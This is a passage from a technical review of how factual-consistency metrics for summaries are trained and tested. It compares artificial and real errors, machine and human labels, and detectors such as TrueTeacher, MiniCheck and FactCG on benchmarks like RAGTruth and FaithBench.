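| ANLI only | | 81.1 | | 85.0 |
| FactEdit | 80.7 | 83.0 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| DocNLI | 81.7 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 82.0 |
| FactCC | 81.2 | 84.2 | 65.1 | 81.3 |
| Falsesum | 87.2 | 87.8 | 69.7 | 75.4 |
| TrueTeacher | 86.2 | 87.9 | 85.7 | 86.0 |

In this experiment, training on Falsesum's artificial errors worked as well on CNN/DM as training on TrueTeacher's real summaries, so a developer who only had to check CNN/DM-style summaries would have gained nothing from using real ones.

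On XSum, TrueTeacher and Falsesum differed by more than 10 points. All four kinds of artificial errors made the metric worse there than training on ANLI alone, and Falsesum, which had helped so much on CNN/DM, lowered its score by 9.6 points. TrueTeacher raised the score by only 1.0 point, so its advantage on XSum was mainly that it did no harm. Results were similar with the much smaller T5-base. With ANLI added, Falsesum and TrueTeacher were within a point of each other on CNN/DM, at 79.9% and 80.4%, but far apart on XSum, at 65.8% and 82.3%.

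These XSum tests are closer to TrueTeacher's training data than to that of the other methods. Gekhman and colleagues call the tests out-of-domain because the training articles all came from CNN/DM. But TrueTeacher's summarisers were trained on XSum, so the summaries they produced already had the short, heavily reworded style of the tests. The other methods started from CNN/DM's references or article sentences, so their training data differed from the tests in both articles and style. The 10-point lead therefore combines the effect of real errors with that of a matching style.

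### Better labels or better summaries

TrueTeacher and Falsesum differ in both their summaries and their labels. To separate the effects of these differences, Gekhman and colleagues built two more training sets. For one, they had FLAN-PaLM relabel Falsesum's examples, whose errors come from a model that refills blanked-out phrases. For the other, they kept TrueTeacher's summaries but flipped some labels at random to lower label accuracy to 83.5%, their estimate for Falsesum. The table shows the average ROC-AUC on *TRUE*'s summaries. Every training set also included ANLI.

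| Summaries | Labels | T5-11B | T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsesum | Falsesum | 80.8% | 73.5% |
| Falsesum | FLAN-PaLM | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Real | FLAN-PaLM, some flipped | 85.5% | 79.1% |
| Real | FLAN-PaLM | 86.4% | 81.9% |

For the larger model, which started at 80.8, better labels alone added 4.5 points, real summaries alone added 4.7, and both together added 5.6. (The paper reports these gains as percentages of the starting score, which are 5.6%, 5.8% and 6.9%.) Gekhman and colleagues conclude that better labels and real summaries matter about equally and complement each other.

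The two improvements complement each other only a little, though. If their effects didn't overlap, they would add up to 9.2 points instead of 5.6. After either one, the other adds only about one point for T5-11B and about three for T5-base. A one-point difference is small compared with the errors in the test labels, which *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) examined using *TRUE* as a case study.

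The random flips are also a much milder treatment than they appear. Suppose a group of similar summaries has a share p that is truly consistent. If random mistakes turn a share a of the "inconsistent" labels into "consistent" and a share b of the "consistent" labels into "inconsistent", the share labelled consistent becomes

a + (1 − a − b)p

This still rises with p as long as a and b add up to less than 1. With 5.5% of labels flipped in both directions, the value is 0.86 for a group with p = 0.9 and 0.23 for a group with p = 0.2. Given enough data, a metric trained on such labels ranks summaries in the same order as it would without the flips, and ROC-AUC measures only the ranking. Random flips should therefore do little harm, and they lowered T5-11B's score by only 0.9 points.

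Falsesum's wrong labels consistently train a metric to treat harmless rewording as an error. The metric then ranks reworded summaries below copied ones, which should do the most harm on XSum.

Two other results in the paper support this explanation. Gekhman and colleagues tried to clean TrueTeacher's labels by prompting FLAN-PaLM to confirm each summary it had labeled consistent. Dropping the doubtful cases removed 15% of the data and made the labels about 5 points more accurate, but the metric's score fell from 86.4% to 86.0%. FLAN-PaLM's mistakes were mostly lenient, with a at about 0.17 and b at about 0.02 in the human check. If these mistakes were spread fairly evenly, they would hardly have changed the ranking, which could also help explain how the student outperformed its teacher.

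Relabelling Falsesum, by contrast, added 4.5 points, although its original labels were probably no less accurate than FLAN-PaLM's (about 92% right, not 83.5%, if Falsesum's unaltered references are all consistent). If so, the gain must come from removing a particular kind of mistake, or from breaking the link between text that looks altered and the label "inconsistent".

The relabelled set also helps to show how much of TrueTeacher's performance comes from its XSum style. Gekhman and colleagues report only the set's overall average, 85.3%, but the separate scores in their main comparison limit where the gain can have come from. With its original labels, Falsesum averaged 67.9% on the two test sets that contain only XSum summaries. Even if relabelling raised it to the best score any method achieved on each of the other three sets, it would still need to average 78% on the two XSum sets to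 reach 85.3% overall. TrueTeacher averaged 82% on those two sets.

By this estimate, correct labels closed at least 10 of the 14 points between Falsesum and TrueTeacher on XSum, even with only altered CNN/DM references as training data. Real errors and familiar style together would then account for at most about 4 points. Wrong labels seem to have caused most of Falsesum's failure on XSum, though the comparison with TrueTeacher alone would have suggested that unrealistic errors were the cause.

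This doesn't settle the question for FactCC or FactEdit, which nobody relabelled in this study. It also doesn't show why TrueTeacher's summaries were useful. The version with flipped labels used summaries that were both real and in XSum's style, so either property could account for its 85.5%. A developer could separate the two by inserting artificial errors into TrueTeacher's consistent summaries and having FLAN-PaLM label the results, which would keep the style and change only the source of the errors.

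Training on real summaries can also introduce shortcuts. Most of TrueTeacher's inconsistent examples come from its two smallest summarisers, and about 70% of its consistent ones come from the three largest. A metric could partly predict the label by recognising the clumsier writing of a small model. This shortcut would work on test sets that also mix weak and strong summarisers, but not on the output of a single strong one.

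### Many machine labels against fewer human ones

TrueTeacher has no human-labelled counterpart, so it can't show what is lost by using machine labels. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compared training on machine labels with training on human labels. Ten models, from BART to GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 102,640 summaries of news, interviews, meetings and other texts. The language model Llama-3-70B labelled every sentence and gave a reason and an error type. The researchers then trained the smaller Llama-3-8B on these labels, and separately on 5,853 human-labelled summaries from earlier projects.

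| Training data for Llama-3-8B | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.4% |
| 5,853 human-labelled summaries | 69.8% |
| 12,830 machine-labelled summaries | 68.6% |
| 25,660 machine-labelled summaries | 71.6% |
| 51,320 machine-labelled summaries | 69.4% |
| 102,640 machine-labelled summaries | 73.4% |

The full machine-labelled set gave the best result. The reasons and error types contributed little, since the model scored about 72% without the error types and slightly more with only yes-or-no labels. The model did not outperform its teacher, Llama-3-70B, which scored 77.3% on the same test.

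The results are too uneven to support the estimate by Oh and colleagues that five machine labels are about as useful as one human label. They based it on the result with 25,660 machine-labelled summaries, but doubling that number to 51,320 lowered the score below that of the human labels. The test contains 439 inconsistent and 1,316 consistent sentences, which gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

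The two training sets also covered different material. About 85% of the test sentences came from summaries of interviews and meetings. The machine-labelled set had about 31,000 summaries of such texts, while the human-labelled set had only 1,241 because most of its labels were for news. Part of the advantage of machine labels is therefore that developers can produce them for whatever kind of text the metric will judge. FactFT might have avoided its worst result if a few thousand machine-labelled XSum summaries could have been added to its training data.

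Developers can't choose which errors real summaries contain, as they can with artificial errors. Oh and colleagues found so few coreference errors in their data that the trained model predicted this type only once in a test on FRANK's summaries, and that prediction was wrong. They suggest deliberately generating summaries with the missing types of error.

More recent training sets follow TrueTeacher in using machine labels, often with the faulty words marked. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) calls synthetic samples insufficient because the mix of errors varies between domains. For its training set, four small language models summarised news and dialogues, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses both real and artificial errors to train a metric that checks a summary while a model is still writing it. One of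 its two training sets consists of TrueTeacher's summaries, in which GPT-4 located the errors, and provides a realistic mix of errors. For the other, GPT-4 wrote summaries with subtle errors, which let the researchers control the types of error and cover a broad range.

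## Training on errors written by large language models

A large language model can write types of error that a training set lacks, such as the coreference errors missing from Oh and colleagues' data. The developer gives it a correct text, defines a type of error, shows a few examples and asks for a version containing one. The developer then prompts a model to check the result and discards whatever fails.

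For the Harwick story, a developer could ask a language model for a false causal link, which word swaps can't create, and get "Harwick council will close its pool because it has only £900,000 for its buildings." The model can also rewrite the whole sentence around the error, leaving fewer odd words that reveal it. But the developer still decides how many errors of each type to request, and the label is right only if the model followed the prompt.

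### HAD's eleven types of error

In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to eleven types of error in summaries, answers, stories and other texts. For each correct text, OpenAI's GPT-4o received the definition of one error type and three examples, and wrote five altered versions. GPT-4o then checked these versions against a list of criteria, and 82.3% passed. The researchers trained versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 90,172 examples, about a third of them correct texts.

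The pass rate mostly measures how often GPT-4o accepted its own output. When two people reviewed each of 1,240 generated examples for a test set, only 66.4% met all the requirements, even though the examples had apparently already passed the filter. Not all of the rejected examples would be mislabelled in training, because reviewers also rejected examples with a different type of error from the one requested. Those examples can still help train a metric that only predicts whether a summary contains an error.

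Most of the errors have little to do with checking a summary against its source. Only two of the eleven types, contradictions of the input and unsupported additions, are errors of factual consistency as defined here. By Xu and colleagues' proportions, these two types account for about 10,000 of the roughly 60,000 errors, and about 36,000 are false or invented claims about the world.

HAD gave the right yes-or-no verdict 89.1% of the time on its own test set. Xu and colleagues also report that it outperformed all the systems they compared it with on FaithBench, which contains real summaries by recent language models. Those systems included GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, but not MiniCheck or a Qwen model trained on real errors. The result shows that a detector trained on inserted errors can work on real summaries, but not that inserted errors are better training data than real ones.

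HAD did less well on the general part of HaluEval, which, unlike the rest, consists of ChatGPT's ordinary answers to user requests. The gap between artificial and real errors may explain this, but so may HAD's lack of outside knowledge. Many of these answers can't be checked without such knowledge, and Xu and colleagues found that HAD often missed factual errors on its own test set for this reason.

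### MiniCheck: deleting the evidence

Among metrics trained on artificial data, the best results on real model output come from an approach that mostly leaves the claim unchanged and alters the source. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, argued that existing metrics had trouble with sentences that contain several facts, and with facts that follow only from several source sentences combined. They built 14,000 training examples to cover both problems, 7,000 with each of two methods.

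The first method starts from a claim that a person wrote for Wikipedia:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a short document that includes all of these sentences in its own words. The claim and this document form a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out, then checks whether the fact still follows from what remains. If it doesn't, the claim and the new document form an unsupported example.

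One claim gives Tijuana Stadium a capacity of 3,000. The supporting document mentions a renovation that doubled the earlier capacity of 1,500. Without the mention of the doubling, the document no longer supports the figure. The check in step 4 was needed because 53% of the documents meant to be unsupportive still supported the claim.

The second method starts from about 300 real news articles. GPT-4 summarises each third of an article in one sentence. A program then deletes the sentences in that third one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. In the Harwick story, "The swimming club may move to Norbridge" would be supported until the program deleted the article's last sentence. The method also pairs each summary sentence with the other two thirds of its article, which may or may not support it.

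MiniCheck's method is less like HAD than *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) suggests when it describes the training data as hallucinated examples synthesised with GPT-4. MiniCheck pairs the same claim with different passages, so a claim can be supported in one example and unsupported in another. The second method produced about 7,000 examples from 1,392 different claims, or about five passages per claim. A classifier that receives only the claim should therefore have little information about the label, whereas in FactCC and DocNLI the altered wording often revealed it.

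Deleting evidence mainly produces claims that the source doesn't support, rather than claims that contradict it, such as "June" where the source says "March". The contradictions in the training set come from 21,000 ANLI examples that Tang, Laban and Durrett added, choosing ones that earlier entailment models had got wrong.

Three of the researchers reviewed 40 examples from each method and agreed on the correct answers. They found that 80% and 78% of the labels matched these answers, though with so few examples, each figure could be off by about 13 points. The reviewers' own individual labels matched the agreed answers only 85% and 88% of the time, so many of these cases were hard to decide.

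### Results on LLM-AggreFact

Tang, Laban and Durrett tested MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they assembled from ten human-labelled datasets, with about 13,000 test items. It includes news summaries, summaries of interviews and council meetings, and answers from chatbots and search engines. All but one of the datasets consist mostly of model output. The researchers left out the HaluEval and SummEdits datasets, whose errors they considered unnatural because language models had been instructed to write them.

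The table shows balanced accuracy with the threshold fixed at the middle of each metric's range. AlignScore is a metric trained on 4.7 million examples from seven existing tasks.

| Metric | Training examples | CNN/DM | XSum | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, ANLI only | 163,000 | 51.2% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| DAE | 95,000 | 50.8% | 59.1% | 64.9% |
| AlignScore | 4.7 million | 52.4% | 71.4% | 70.4% |
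| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 35,000 | 69.9% | 74.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, prompted | | 66.7% | 76.5% | 75.3% |

MiniCheck almost matched GPT-4 on average, and running the whole test set cost $0.24 with MiniCheck, compared with $107 with GPT-4. MiniCheck's lead over GPT-4 on CNN/DM could easily be due to chance, because only about 56 of those test summaries are inconsistent and the margin of error is around 6 points.

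Trained on only the 21,000 ANLI examples, the same model averaged 59.9%. Adding the 7,000 artificial examples from the first method raised the average to 71.5%, and adding those from the second method instead raised it to 72.7%. Either method alone provided most of the 14.8-point gain, even though the first method's documents were entirely machine-written.

More than half of that gain came from MiniCheck's scores already falling on the right side of the 0.5 threshold. When the researchers tuned the threshold for each dataset on human-labelled examples, the ANLI-only model rose to 69.1% and MiniCheck only to 75.1%, which cut the difference to 6.0 points. This part of the gain is very useful to a developer with no labelled summaries, but much less useful to one who can tune the threshold on a few hundred.

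Tang, Laban and Durrett also tried a simpler method, in which GPT-4 inserted errors directly into summary sentences. A model trained on 7,000 such examples did worse than guessing on held-out examples from MiniCheck's first method. This supports their view that inserted errors don't teach a model to combine evidence from several sentences. But the test examples were also artificial and came from MiniCheck's own method, so the result doesn't show which method works better on real summaries.

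### Claims that are still too simple

Claims in real summaries were more complex than MiniCheck's examples, even though those examples were meant to be demanding. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *FactCG* by having GPT-4o break source documents into linked facts, then counting how many of them each supported claim combined. "The club that Owen Pike chairs may move to a pool that reopened in June" combines three: Pike chairs the club, the club may move to Norbridge, and the Norbridge pool reopened in June. The real summaries came from RAGTruth, a human-labelled collection of output from six language models.

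| Linked facts in the claim | MiniCheck, second method | Real summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One | 71.0% | 42.7% |
| Two | 22.6% | 36.6% |
| Three or more | 6.4% | 20.6% |

MiniCheck's procedure also creates shorter claims from parts of each summary sentence, which probably explains much of the difference. Either way, careful design had dealt with one kind of mismatch but left another that nobody had measured.

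Lei and colleagues tried to fix this by generating claims from chains of three or four linked facts. A language model removed one of the facts from the document to make an unsupported example. The deletion determines the label, so no language model has to judge whether the claim is supported. They made more examples from question-answering datasets that require several steps of reasoning, and added about 16,700 examples in all to MiniCheck's training data.

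They compared the two training sets on a version of LLM-AggreFact with eleven datasets:

| Base model | MiniCheck's data | With FactCG's data added |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74.4% | 75.4% |
| Flan-T5 | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| DeBERTa | 74.1% | 77.2% |

The best version scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, which scored 75.9%. However, Lei and colleagues tuned the trained metrics' thresholds on human labels from each dataset, so the lead depends partly on those labels. They also ran each experiment only once.

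For news summaries, the benefit is less clear. On CNN/DM, the extra data raised scores by 10.1 points with DeBERTa and 5.2 with RoBERTa but lowered them by 0.3 with Flan-T5. On XSum, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 2.1.

Another test by Lei and colleagues suggests that these metrics often reach the right verdict without combining the evidence. They took Wikipedia claims that need at least two source sentences and deleted one of the necessary sentences. A metric passed if it accepted the claim with the full document and rejected it after the deletion. The DeBERTa version of MiniCheck passed on 26.5% of the claims and FactCG's on 33.9%. The metrics' developers had made much of the training data by deleting evidence, so an unfamiliar kind of error can't explain these low scores.

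*FaithLens* lists ClearCheck as a further successor, a metric trained on synthetic data to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

### The argument for inserting errors

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, by Qiu and colleagues, gives practical reasons for inserting errors besides the rarity of real ones and the cost of labelling them. Real errors are unpredictable and vary from model to model. When developers insert an error, they know exactly where it is and what the correct wording should be. They can also generate new test examples, which helps if the old ones leak into models' training data.

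The HaluCheck benchmark pairs correct texts with altered ones in English and Chinese. Its prompts were written after a check of which details language models get wrong most often. Numbers and dates ranked high, so altered figures became a main error type. Three language models wrote the alterations, and an example stayed in the benchmark only if all three rated it highly. In a manual check of the English texts, about 98% of the alterations were valid.

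Much of HaluCheck tests knowledge of the world. In the text section, the model has to spot a false statement about a real person or place without a source to compare it with. The other section is closer to checking a summary, because the model has to judge whether an AI agent's steps fit the user's request and the results its tools returned.

Qiu and colleagues ran the same 14 language models on HaluCheck and on natural errors to test whether performance on the first predicts performance on the second. Accuracy on the two had a correlation of 0.95 for English text but only 0.17 for agents, although the correlation for the share of agent errors caught was 0.87. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and almost any sensible test would rank models that far apart in a similar order. Researchers also disagree about which data is natural. Qiu and colleagues drew some of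 their natural examples from the FAVA collection, but Belikova and Rykov class its benchmark as synthetic.

A dataset that is good for testing models may not be good for training them. Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on examples from HaluCheck, and both improved on the HaluCheck test set. On outside data, the models did better on Chinese text but worse on English text and on agents. The researchers suspect the declines occurred because the errors and their contexts differed too much from those in training.

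The usual explanation fits the agent result, since those test errors occurred naturally, but it doesn't fit the English result. The English test set used questions from HaluEval, for which a language model had written wrong answers on request. So training on one set of prompted errors made the models worse at detecting another. Prompted errors evidently aren't all alike, and a metric can overfit to one developer's prompts.

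### The same detector on inserted and real errors

Belikova and Rykov call for controlled tests of how detectors cope with differently constructed data. *PrefixNLI* comes close to providing one. Its detectors judge unfinished summaries, and count a fragment as supported if some continuation would make it consistent with the source. One test set comes from SummEdits, in which a language model edited correct summaries and people judged the results. The other comes from the real model output in RAGTruth. The table gives F1 for detecting unsupported fragments:

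| Detector | Edited summaries | Real output |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 72.9% | 33.3% |
| MiniTrue | 69.8% | 27.5% |
| MiniTruePrefixes | 78.1% | 47.6% |

All three did far worse on real output, but F1 also depends on how common errors are. The researchers balanced the edited set so that half of its fragments were unsupported, but did not describe balancing the real one. Suppose a detector catches 70% of unsupported fragments and wrongly flags 20% of supported ones. If half of all fragments are unsupported, its F1 is 74%. If only 7% are, the same detector's F1 is 32%. The rarity of real errors could therefore account for a drop as large as MiniCheck's.

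Comparisons within each column don't have this problem. MiniTrue, trained on ANLI and the machine-labelled real summaries from TrueTeacher, did worse than MiniCheck on both test sets. So training on real summaries gave it no visible advantage, even on real errors. But the two detectors use different language models, and neither was built for unfinished sentences.

MiniTruePrefixes is MiniTrue trained further on fragments of TrueTeacher's summaries and of summaries with errors written by GPT-4. This added 8.3 points on edited summaries and 20.1 on real output. The training combined the two kinds of error and also taught the model to handle fragments, so the improvement can't be credited to either kind of error.

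*HalluPeer* offers more direct evidence that training on inserted errors can help detectors find real ones. Its detector caught every genuine error in the peer reviews it was tested on, though it also raised many false alarms. Models without this training found considerably fewer of the genuine errors. Whether such training is worthwhile also depends on how well the alternatives work. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested popular detectors on answers based on retrieved documents, and found that prompting a language model to judge the answers was competitive.

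### Provoking real errors

Some developers now set up conditions in which a model is likely to make errors, rather than having errors written deliberately. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) had 24 language models answer questions in 14 languages without the context they needed. A program then marked the faulty words, which gave almost 64,000 training examples. For about half of its questions, *RAGognizer* (2026) gave models retrieved documents that didn't contain the answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then marked the unsupported words in the 18,492 responses collected. *RAGognizer* used this approach because earlier work had found that natural errors differ from synthetic ones.

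Provoked errors are worded like real ones because the model isn't told to make mistakes, but the mix of error types is still artificial. Belikova and Rykov call such data "semi-natural" and warn that it contains too many of the errors that the chosen conditions encourage. A summariser given only half of the Harwick story would probably invent missing details, but have fewer chances to confuse the Harwick pool with the one in Norbridge.

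## How metrics perform as summarisation models change

Because summarisation models keep changing, even a metric trained on real errors can do well on summaries from one generation of models and badly on those from the next. In a study first posted in 2022 and revised in 2023, Tang and colleagues tested this by sorting AggreFact's human-labelled summaries by the age of the model that generated them.

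### From early neural summarisers to BART

The oldest group contains models such as the pointer-generator network, which predate the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The middle group contains early Transformers such as BERTSum, and the newest contains BART, PEGASUS and T5. Each metric got its own threshold for every dataset and age group, tuned on separate labelled summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy on CNN/DM for six of the nine metrics:

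| Metric | Oldest models | Early Transformers | BART, PEGASUS, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| SummaC without training | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% |
| ChatGPT, yes-or-no prompt | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| DAE | 69.7% | 67.9% | 59.4% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |

All nine metrics did worse on summaries from the newest group of models than on those from the oldest. Tang and colleagues report an average drop of about 10 points, which fits the five conventional metrics, but scores from the four ChatGPT prompts they tried fell by 16 points on average. According to the researchers, this is because old models made obvious errors, such as repetition, while newer models make subtler ones.

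Artificial training data can't be the main cause of this decline. QAFactEval and QuestEval compare answers drawn from the summary with answers drawn from the source, and this version of DAE was trained on human-labelled XSum summaries. SummaC-Conv used artificial examples only to train its small final layer.

The drop for any single metric is less certain than the general decline. When Tang and colleagues used one threshold for all the newest CNN/DM summaries instead of separate ones, QAFactEval's score rose from 61.6% to 67.8%, and SummaC-Conv's fell from 70.3% to 61.0%. The separate thresholds were probably unreliable, because the team had only 459 labelled summaries in this group for tuning them, spread over several datasets.

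Pooling all the summaries hides the decline. The oldest models wrote 70% of the CNN/DM test summaries, so a pooled score mostly reflects how well a metric detects errors that current models rarely make. QAFactEval's three scores, weighted by the number of summaries, average about 76%, far above its score on the newest group. The ranking also changes, as QuestEval came last of the nine metrics on the oldest summaries but first on the newest when each metric had a single threshold. However, its lead over the other conventional metrics was not statistically significant.

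XSum showed no such pattern. QAFactEval rose from 60.5% on the oldest models to 65.9% on the newest, SummaC-Conv stayed at about 67%, and the ChatGPT prompts did best on the middle group. One possible reason is that both old and new models mostly made the same kind of error on XSum, adding facts from outside the article.

### GPT-3's summaries

BART, PEGASUS and T5 learned to summarise by imitating reference summaries. GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, needed only an instruction such as "Summarize the above article in 3 sentences", so its summaries didn't follow the style of any dataset. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3 with BRIO, then the best model trained on CNN/DM and XSum, and with T0, which was trained on many tasks, including summarisation on both datasets.

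Crowd workers read summaries of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 recent BBC articles, with three workers for each article. A majority chose GPT-3's summary as the best, or one of the best, for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles. BRIO's figures were 36% and 20%, and T0's were 8% and 30%.

The researchers then ran existing metrics on summaries of 500 older articles from each of four datasets, adding PEGASUS to the comparison. The table shows the average scores from two trained metrics on two of the datasets. A higher score means the metric rates the summaries as more consistent.

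| Summariser | DAE, CNN | DAE, XSum | FactCC, CNN | FactCC, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| BRIO | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| T0 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Goyal and colleagues report that GPT-3 got low factuality scores on every dataset except XSum, although they rarely found errors in its summaries. DAE's scores fit this pattern, but FactCC scored GPT-3 above BRIO and T0 on CNN. No metric reproduced the workers' order of preference on both kinds of article.

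The researchers noticed that more abstractive summarisers generally got lower scores. In the summaries of BBC articles, 42% of GPT-3's word pairs were new, compared with 61% of BRIO's and 67% of T0's, and GPT-3 scored highest on XSum, which also consists of BBC articles. Copying may explain GPT-3's higher scores there, but its summaries may also have been more accurate, since workers who disliked BRIO's BBC summaries often mentioned misleading or incorrect information.

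The study shows that metric scores didn't follow readers' preferences. It only suggests that the metrics scored GPT-3's accuracy incorrectly, because nobody counted the errors in these summaries and people can prefer a summary for reasons other than accuracy. Goyal and colleagues offer two reasons why the scores might have been wrong. Some trained metrics had learned to reward the properties of reference summaries, which GPT-3 doesn't imitate. Others needed no such training, but their developers had chosen the components by testing them on the errors of earlier summarisers.

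### Old and new checkers on RAGTruth

Later test sets contain human labels for the output of large language models. In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), six models from 2023 each summarised 943 news articles, and two annotators marked the unsupported words in every summary. GPT-3.5 wrote 54 faulty summaries, GPT-4 wrote 74, the three sizes of Llama 2 wrote between 212 and 434 each, and Mistral-7B wrote 617.

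Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to find the faulty summaries in the RAGTruth test set. It found 97.6% of them, but only 31.5% of the summaries it flagged were faulty, so it flagged about three times as many summaries as were faulty. Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model trained on the rest of RAGTruth, found 54.9% of the faulty summaries, and 64.0% of those it flagged were faulty. Its F1 score was 59.1%, compared with 47.6% for GPT-4 Turbo.

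Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examines 1,546 cases, from all of RAGTruth's tasks, in which refined labels differ from the original ones. In 676 of them, the original annotators had marked no error. One error they missed changes "100 people", made up of 95 passengers and five crew, to 100 passengers and five crew.

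Natural errors can be hard to detect even after training on errors from the same collection. Chen and colleagues report that a fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval's question-answering set, where ChatGPT had written the errors on request. On two sets of natural errors, one of them from RAGTruth, it reached only 66% to 69%.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports results for the same checkers on four test sets, which allows a direct comparison between generations of summarisation models. The AggreFact column contains only summaries by BART, PEGASUS and T5. TofuEval contains summaries of council meetings by early chatbots such as GPT-3.5, and FaithBench contains summaries by models from 2024. The figures are balanced accuracy for whole summaries.

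| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueTeacher | 77.6% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 53.3% |
| AlignScore | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 74.2% | 66.3% | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini, prompted | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

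From AggreFact to RAGTruth, the first three checkers' scores fell by 8 to 20 points, while those of GPT-4o and o3-mini rose slightly. RAGTruth's summaries are therefore harder to check only for certain checkers. These include TrueTeacher, which was trained on real summaries, but all from T5 models.

Length is part of the problem, since the summaries in RAGTruth's test set average 124 words. When a language model first split each summary into single claims, AlignScore's result on RAGTruth rose from 52.8% to 67.9%, and the smaller MiniCheck's rose from 66.3% to 70.5%. TrueTeacher's fell to 56.5%, so length doesn't explain its failure. The larger MiniCheck shows that a specialised checker can keep its accuracy on newer summaries, at least on these two sets.

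### FaithBench's selected cases

Every checker did badly on *FaithBench*, but Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) chose its summaries for their difficulty. They started with summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They then ran five popular checkers and kept the articles for which the checkers disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. The published set has 660 summaries of 66 articles, though later studies use a version with 750.

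Selecting cases where checkers disagree pushes their accuracy towards 50%. When two checkers disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on those cases is 50%, however good they are elsewhere. With five checkers split three to two, the average is either 60% or 40%. In the original study, balanced accuracy ranged from 45% for GPT-3.5 to 58% for GPT-4 Turbo. MiniCheck wasn't used to select the cases, and its three versions still scored only 50% to 55%, so the cases are hard for other checkers too. But the results can't show how often a checker fails on ordinary summaries from 2024.

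Human annotators also found these cases hard. Most specialised in this kind of error, yet their agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, agreement on the clear cases reached an alpha of 0.748. Bao and colleagues also gave separate labels to additions that most readers would welcome and to those that reasonable people could dispute. About 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained a welcome addition and nothing worse. Claude ranks fifth of the ten models if such additions are tolerated and seventh under the strict rule.

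The table's FaithBench results come from an easier version of the task that leaves out both borderline groups. Even on this version, the best result from any prompt was 68.8%, by o3-mini. Its score rose to 84.0% when the prompt included the other nine summaries of the same article with their human labels. This technique, called FaithJudge, is useful for testing new summarisers on the same articles, but not for articles that have no labelled summaries.

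### Detectors that reproduce their training set's error rate

The share of errors in the training data can also make a detector fail on newer or older summaries. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six human-labelled datasets, with 6,461 examples, to test whether detectors can find the exact unsupported words. Its three sets of summaries have very different error rates. On average, 3.0% of a summary's words are unsupported in RAGTruth, 15.4% in FaithBench, and 46.6% in the XSum summaries labelled by Maynez and colleagues, which come from much older models.

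The Llama-2-13B detector trained on RAGTruth marked few words in all three sets. The distribution of its predicted error rates stayed close to that of its training data, even where true error rates were much higher. By contrast, the detector from *When Models Lie, We Learn* was trained on data in which 96% of the answers contained an error, and it marked far too much in sets where errors were rare.

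Basic probability explains this behaviour. Suppose a share π of the training words is unsupported, and a detector finds evidence that is L times as likely for an unsupported word as for a supported one. If the detector has learned accurate probabilities, it considers the word more likely unsupported than not when

L > (1 − π) / π

For RAGTruth, with π = 0.03, the evidence ratio L has to exceed 32. The threshold should be 5.5 for FaithBench and 1.1 for the old XSum summaries. A detector trained on RAGTruth therefore uses a threshold that is far too high for the other two sets, even if it calculates L perfectly.

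The table shows average F1 for marking unsupported words:

| Detector | RAGTruth | FaithBench | Old XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.357 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 0.695 | 0.307 | 0.559 |
| Detector from *When Models Lie, We Learn* | 0.053 | 0.225 | 0.547 |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.514 |

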